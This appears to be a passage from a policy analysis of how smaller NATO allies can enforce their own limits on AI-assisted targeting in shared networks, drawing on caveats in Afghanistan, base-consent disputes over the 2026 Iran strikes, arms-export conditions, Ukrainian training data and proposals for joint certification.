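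A ban is also harder to keep when the banned function is built into a system that an ally buys. An ally could buy American artillery without cluster shells because the shells were sold separately. Software that ranks targets, however, may come inside a command system that the ally wants for other reasons. The ally can refuse to use that function only if it can find the function and switch it off.

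Article 21 would also be harder to apply to autonomous weapons, because it assumes that an officer can recognise a partner's banned act. In a shared targeting network, an officer who passes on a vehicle's position may not know whether a person or a program will approve the strike. If governments copied the clause into a treaty on autonomous weapons, the British reading would probably protect the officer unless the officer had expressly requested an autonomous attack. Under the Cluster Munition Coalition's reading, knowingly supplying the target could count as forbidden assistance. Either way, the officer would need information about the partner's weapons that the partner might prefer to keep secret.

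## How can smaller allies make their rules count?

A country can most easily keep a strict rule when it fights with its own weapons and information. The rule is hardest to keep on a targeting network shared with allies, such as the one NATO is planning. According to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, the alliance's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative would set up an AI-assisted network of sensors and drones along the border with Russia and its allies. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) asks whose limit applies on such a network when allies have different rules and a machine acts before anyone can review its choice.

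### One strike by three allies

Oktenli describes three positions that allies might take on autonomous strikes. The table assigns each one to an invented ally.

| Ally | What it supplies | Its own limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | The radar that finds the target | A person must approve each strike |
| B | The armed drone | No approval needed inside an agreed area |
| C | The network and its settings | No special authority needed for self-defence |

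Suppose A's radar picks up a lorry heading towards allied troops. The lorry is carrying fuel for a village, but the network rates it 88% likely to be a missile launcher. C's officers have set the threshold at 85%, so the network assigns the lorry to B's drone, which destroys it twenty seconds later.

A's rules would have required someone to look at the lorry first, while B's and C's rules allowed the strike. Oktenli thinks responsibility could fall on the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensor supplied the target, or the commander whose settings determined the threshold, but nobody has decided in advance which of them should be held responsible.

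Under existing practice, a national caveat binds the forces of the government that sets it, so B's limit governs B's drone. A's limit doesn't apply to a weapon A does not own, unless A attached a condition to its data that the network can enforce. The loosest relevant rule therefore prevails, so restraint in a shared network is close to a weakest-link good.

Oktenli argues that the commander may have no time to resolve the conflict, because allies build these networks to act faster than a commander can decide, whereas NATO's targeting doctrine relies on deliberate stages with the commander's decisions between them. This is convincing for the twenty seconds before the strike, but less so for the days before it, when C's officers chose 85% and could have asked A's government whether it agreed.

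A's contribution is also becoming harder to isolate. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that Link 16, the older allied radio network, carries only targets that a sensor has already identified. A country could in principle mark such a target as its own. Newer systems like Ukraine's Delta combine raw data from many sensors and can find targets that no single sensor would detect. If A's radar supplied a tenth of the evidence for a target, it is unclear whether A's rule should apply to the whole strike.

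### The strictest limit as the default

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before it joins a shared system. The system would then apply the strictest declared threshold, log which one it used, and let allies practise their disagreements in exercises. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a more technical scheme, in which each state records its caveats in a registry and software on both sides checks the same version of them before acting. Under either scheme, the network would have waited for someone to approve the strike on the lorry.

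How much human review slows targeting depends on how many targets need review. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites one European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or 125 an hour. If a person spent five minutes on each, about ten reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, which an alliance could staff. But *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, calls for more than ten times the present targeting capacity without more staff. If the same reviewers had to handle ten times as many targets, five minutes per target would shrink to thirty seconds, and approval could become a formality.

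Adding reviewers does not help if a drone can see a vehicle for only forty seconds and approval takes ninety. Defence against incoming missiles is even more urgent. Allies could reduce this problem by declaring separate thresholds for missiles, vehicles and people.

The default would also give the strictest ally great power over the others. In the earlier example, where three allies would choose 2, 6 and 8 units of restraint, the default would set the whole network at 8. The best common level was 5.3 if restraint burdened all three equally, and about 2.6 if it burdened the leader far more. An ally with few weapons on the network would lose little by declaring an extreme limit, so it could in effect veto everyone else's strikes. The others would have a strong reason to leave that ally out.

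A narrower rule would apply an ally's limit only to strikes that use its data or weapons. If A's radar contributed to 30 of every 100 targets, A's rule would slow 30 strikes instead of 100. This seems a better compromise than Oktenli's default, though it works only where the network can trace whose data each strike used.

Governments may also be reluctant to declare their limits. *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald's study of the war in Afghanistan, reports that many countries classified their rules of engagement. Some restrictions were unwritten, and allies discovered them only when a unit declined a task. A registry would force governments to decide on such restrictions beforehand, but an enemy who stole a copy would learn exactly how long the network would pause.

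### What the law requires of a cautious ally

Most NATO members have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires them to review whether each new weapon complies with international law. The United States has not joined, though it reviews its weapons under its own policy. In the example, B would have to review the drone before using it, but A has no clear duty to review a weapon that it neither owns nor operates.

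AI strains this review process because it takes place before use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out that updates and further training can change how a system behaves, which undermines judging it in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* identifies a separate risk, that a retrained system may no longer match the one lawyers examined. Allies also cannot easily learn from each other's reviews. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), no government has yet published one for a cyber tool that runs on AI.

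If the strike broke the law, B would be the obvious state to hold responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* relies on the principle that a state is responsible for its armed forces' conduct, whoever or whatever carried out the action. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, finds this less straightforward, because the law of state responsibility presupposes human conduct, and an operator who formally supervises a machine but cannot influence the outcome may not provide it. Both arguments are reasons to examine earlier decisions, such as the one to put the drone on the network.

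An ally that helps with an unlawful strike could be responsible for its help, though not for the strike itself. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility covers a state that aids another's unlawful act "with knowledge of the circumstances", provided the act would also be unlawful if the assisting state committed it. Milanovic (2021) explains in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* that shared intelligence can count as aid if it contributed significantly to the act.

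Lawyers disagree about whether the assisting state must intend to facilitate the unlawful act or only know about it. The article refers to knowledge, but the Commission's official commentary requires intent. Milanovic would require intent but define it broadly, to cover a state that knows an unlawful result will follow without wanting it, and one that deliberately avoids finding out. For serious violations of the law of war, Milanovic thinks that knowingly taking a risk can be enough.

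On this reading, A would probably not be complicit in the strike on the lorry, since it had no reason to expect the mistake, and an honest mistake may not be unlawful anyway. That would change if A kept sending data after the network's logs showed a series of such strikes, even if A had refused to read the logs.

The same rule gives A no remedy when a partner breaks only A's own policy. International law may not require a person to approve every strike, so B may be acting lawfully when it ignores A's policy requiring this. A also has no remedy under the rule when a treaty ban binds A but not B, because B's act is lawful for B. The ban on cluster munitions therefore needs its own prohibition on assistance, which is also why the dispute over Article 21 matters.

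A cautious ally can still use its legal duties to justify requests for test results or strike logs. Such requests may sound like accusations, but they are easier to make if the government can say that its lawyers require the information. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016) calls for states to be more open about the help they give each other and how they understand the law governing it.

### Caveats in Afghanistan

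Saideman and Auerswald interviewed about 85 officials and officers about how caveats worked in NATO's Afghan mission between 2003 and 2009. NATO commanders faced between 50 and 80 known restrictions. Each national force had an officer who held a "red card" and could tell the coalition that their country would not take part in an operation.

Germany kept most of its troops in the north of Afghanistan and, until 2009, told NATO that they could not use lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent. Because of these limits, German mentors stayed behind when the Afghan battalions they had trained moved south to fight. Most of the sixteen countries with more than 500 troops in Afghanistan had significant caveats at some point in the war. By 2009, six of the sixteen imposed loose restrictions, six imposed tight ones and four were in between.

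Caveats bound only the troops of the country that set them, and commanders worked around those troops. The Canadian general Rick Hillier, who commanded the NATO force, often used other countries' soldiers because Canada's rules were so restrictive, and he called the Canadian battalion "CAN'T BAT". The United States nearly doubled its force in 2009, partly because of allied restrictions and a shortage of troops.

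Allies that restricted their troops also lost influence. Saideman and Auerswald judge that Canada came to have more say than Germany once Canada loosened its rules, although Germany had more troops. A caveat can thus keep a government's own soldiers within its limits but reduce its influence over decisions about other allies' soldiers, which is a problem for a smaller ally that wants to change the leader's rules.

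Caveats on AI would need a different design. Many of the caveats in Afghanistan required an officer to phone home for permission. Canadian officials sometimes took 24 hours or more to answer, and in 2008 a French mentoring team reached an operation about a day late because it needed approval from Paris. A targeting network cannot wait that long, so a government would have to write its answer into the software beforehand. Software may make caveats more reliable, since it will not depart from its instructions, but it also removes the officer who could recognise an exceptional case.

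The study may help predict which allies will impose caveats on AI. In Afghanistan, multiparty governments usually imposed restrictions, because the least enthusiastic party could demand conditions before agreeing to send troops. Under strong presidents and single-party governments, restrictions varied with the leader's experience. Public opinion and terrorist threats did not explain the pattern well. Carleton University's *NATO in Afghanistan* describes a later book in which Auerswald and Saideman extended this argument, drawing on more than 250 interviews. Germany and the Netherlands are therefore more likely than Britain to attach lasting limits to a shared network. Their limits will probably also be harder to change, because several parties must agree to loosen them.

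### Consent to the use of bases

A host country can refuse to let an ally use its territory for an operation it opposes. The American and Israeli attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested this power.

Britain first refused to let the United States use its bases. On 1 March it allowed their use for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", destroying Iranian missiles at their source. On 20 March it extended the permission to strikes on sites Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. Chatham House's *Starmer's handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026) calls the policy one of "gradual concessions".

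Britain would have risked sharing legal responsibility for the attack if it had accepted the first American request, according to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026). The same commentary casts doubt on whether Britain's conditions were practical. American pilots were allowed to strike missile sites that threatened Britain's regional allies but not those that threatened only American forces or Israel, and many sites probably threatened all of them. A condition on AI would be even harder to police. If Britain had allowed only strikes that a person had approved, it would have needed American targeting records to check compliance.

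Spain refused outright to let the United States use the Rota and Morón bases for the war. On 3 March, President Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain. Hussein and Naishadham (2026), in *Trump threatens Spain with trade war*, note that it was unclear how he could, since the EU negotiates trade for all 27 members. Spain did not give way. By the end of March it had also closed its airspace to American military aircraft involved in the war, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that NATO basing arrangements would have to be "reexamined" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June, Rubio said that the refusal made Washington reconsider staying in the alliance, according to Ara's *Rubio says Spain's refusal of the use of the Morón and Rota* (2026).

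Spain's refusal worked as a rule about its own territory but did little to restrain the war. Fifteen American aircraft left the two bases after the attacks began, according to flight-tracking data in Militarnyi's *Spain Refuses to Provide USA with Air Bases for Strikes on Iran*, and the campaign continued from elsewhere. A senior American official said that US forces needed no help "from Spain or anyone else" (The Spanish Eye's *White House hits back at Spain after country closes airspace* (2026)). The claim was partly bravado, since Washington had asked for the bases, but the pace of the campaign makes it believable. RUSI cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours.

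Refusing consent does not guarantee safety either. Chatham House points out that Iran struck Gulf states hosting American bases even though those states said they had allowed no attacks from their soil.

### Conditions in contracts

Suppliers already use contracts and export rules to control how their customers fight. Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow missiles, known in France as SCALP, but Kyiv could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia. ECFR explains that the mission-planning software and data fell under American arms-export rules, which gave the United States a veto over such strikes even though the American component was modest.

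Smaller allies can hold similar power over parts they make. In August 2026 Britain agreed to let MBDA, which makes the SCALP missile, release classified information about the missile's British components so that Ukraine could assemble it. Britain could instead have refused or set conditions.

Buyers have less power, but they can ask for the right to test each update, see logs and set their own thresholds. The best time to ask is before signing. In the earlier example, an ally would at first tolerate a loss of 4 before leaving its supplier, but 7 once its staff and data depended on the product. The supplier may therefore refuse a clause in the second contract that it would have accepted in the first.

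The US Government Reference Architecture, software for running drones from many manufacturers, is officially open source. But European manufacturers told ECFR that they could not see substantial parts of the code, and the US Air Force manages its updates. An ally that adopted it could not fully check what the software enabled its drones to do.

### Scarce data

Ukraine's battlefield data is the clearest example of a smaller partner having something that larger, richer ones need. The Record's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) reports that the Avengers AI Labs collection contains about 5 million images and video frames. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

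Ukraine obtained a lot in return for access. In the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, Britain offers help from its universities, researchers and companies, and the two countries will explore low-power AI chips for drones. Germany had made a similar agreement in April 2026 for data from Delta and other systems.

Ukraine also lets governments and companies train their models on a Ukrainian platform but does not let them take the raw footage, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Opens Secure Battlefield Data to Allies for AI Training*. If relations soured, Kyiv could close the platform, though it could not recall models that partners had already trained. The threat of closure would still matter, because a model trained on last year's vehicles and camouflage gradually becomes less accurate.

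Neither the British announcement nor The Record mentions any limit on how Britain may use the trained models. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). Ukraine bargained for technology and support, as a country at war would. A NATO member could ask for safety conditions instead, for example by sharing pictures of vehicles in Arctic snow only with armies that keep a person in charge of each strike. There is no public example of an ally doing this, and few allies at peace own anything as valuable as Ukraine's footage.

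### Specialising in testing

An ally that cannot build the most advanced AI might become the best at testing it. Testing is close to a best-shot good, meaning one whose value to the alliance depends mainly on the best single contribution, so Olson and Zeckhauser's argument for specialisation applies to it. The argument is stronger if the ally has terrain that American ranges lack.

A testing centre gains influence only if other governments refuse to buy without its approval. Suppose certification costs a supplier 60, and each small ally's order brings a profit of 20. No supplier would pay for one ally's certificate. If six allies demanded the same certificate, their orders would bring a profit of 120 and the supplier would comply. If each ally demanded its own certificate, the supplier would face costs of 360 for the same 120 and would sell elsewhere.

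ECFR wants an independent multinational authority, instead of a single state, to certify and distribute the software that connects allied forces. All participating governments could read the source code. The model is Linux, an operating system that many companies adapt while a foundation maintains its core. American suppliers have good reasons to resist opening their code, so the authority would depend on customers who were prepared to refuse to buy from them. There is no evidence yet that a smaller ally's certificate has stopped an American military system or forced a change in one.

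### A European pool

Allies that built systems together would have an alternative to a stronger ally's systems. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO members promised to develop a warfighting cloud and AI models that work together. But existing funding is spread thinly. The European Defence Fund pays roughly €1 billion a year towards joint research on every kind of military technology. The EU's SAFE scheme, adopted in 2025, offers up to €150 billion in loans for arms purchases, with AI among the eligible fields. Neither is dedicated to a common command system. Britain alone plans to spend more than £1 billion on its Digital Targeting Web, which will connect its own sensors and weapons.

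Collective-goods theory predicts that a European pool will be too small. Suppose each unit of a shared system costs 1 and, when there are Q units, another is worth 4/Q to Germany, 3/Q to France, 2/Q to Poland and 1/Q to the Netherlands. Germany would build 4 units and the others none, although 10 would be best for the four together.

The American product makes the shortfall worse. Suppose it already does the work of 6 European units, leaving aside its price. Another unit is then worth only 0.67 to Germany, so nobody builds anything, even though it is worth 1.67 to the four countries together and they would gain by adding 4 units. If the four governments thought they could count on the American system for only 2 units, Germany would build 2 more. Europeans are therefore most likely to expand a pool when they trust the United States least.

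The example treats the pool as a good that nobody can withhold, but members could use passwords and licences to keep countries that did not pay from using the software. This would greatly reduce free-riding. Opening the code to everyone, as supporters of transparency would like, would weaken that protection. ECFR limits access to participating governments, which is a reasonable compromise.

Another difficulty is that governments like to fund their own companies, so spending may rise without producing one shared system. France already has Arcadia, and Poland has chosen Maven. ECFR accepts that a separate European architecture would be expensive, but argues that losing control of the software behind Europe's armed forces could cost more.

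### A joint baseline for NATO and the EU

A common rulebook might be cheaper than a common system. The GLOBSEC US Foundation proposes a shared NATO–EU baseline of "responsibility by design", which would build accountability into military AI from the start while leaving each organisation its own role. NATO cares most about forces that can work together, and the EU about control over technology and industry. The foundation fears "unmanaged decoupling", in which the two develop incompatible data systems and tests and discover the problem in a crisis. It expects decisions in the next two to three years to determine whether this happens.

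Twenty-three countries belong to both the EU and NATO, so many ministries would have to follow two sets of rules unless the two coordinate. But *The Union, the Star and the Eagle* (Spatafora, 2026), a study from the EU's security research institute, finds that most cooperation takes place between staff, and that different membership and fears of duplication limit anything more ambitious. The EU's treaty also leaves national security to its members (*Blind spots in AI governance*, European Student Think Tank, 2025), which makes a binding military rulebook unlikely. In NATO, the United States could block a text it disliked.

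The main practical objection is delay. RUSI recommends that allies align their targeting policies and keep legal safeguards strong, but an army facing Russia may not want to wait for either. Whether a baseline slows deployment depends on the testing it replaces. Suppose six armies want the same program, and one team tests it for each army in turn, taking two months each time. The first army gets the program after two months and the last after twelve. A single, more thorough test that all six accept might take five months. The armies would then get the program two months sooner on average, but the first would wait three months longer.

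The objection is a serious one, because the first army in the queue may well be the one nearest the threat. Allies could let such an army start using a program early, for its own use only, while the common test continues. Writing the baseline could take much longer than using it, judging by the uncertain fate of NATO's certification standard.

### When the leader can go without

All these sources of leverage are stronger when the leading ally has worse alternatives. Suppose an American operation gains 10 from a Spanish base and would gain 7 from the next best one. Washington will tolerate conditions that reduce its gain by up to 3, and will move its aircraft if Spain asks for more. If the countries with the next best bases made the same demand as Spain, and the best remaining alternative were worth only 2, Washington would tolerate conditions that reduced its gain by up to 8.

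European governments did not act together in March 2026. While Spain refused and Britain negotiated, Trump said Germany had been "helping out" by giving American forces access to its bases. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was beside him when he said it. Chatham House's *Sánchez's principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz's silence* (2026) criticised Merz for not objecting to the threats against Spain.

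A host can earn goodwill in Washington by dropping a condition that other hosts share, so a common condition is a collective good. Every cautious ally would like Washington to accept it, but each would prefer that another ally do the arguing. Allies in a shared targeting network face the same choice. If only one ally insists on human approval, the others can take its radar off the network and use someone else's. They would lose some coverage, and the cautious ally would lose the network's warnings.
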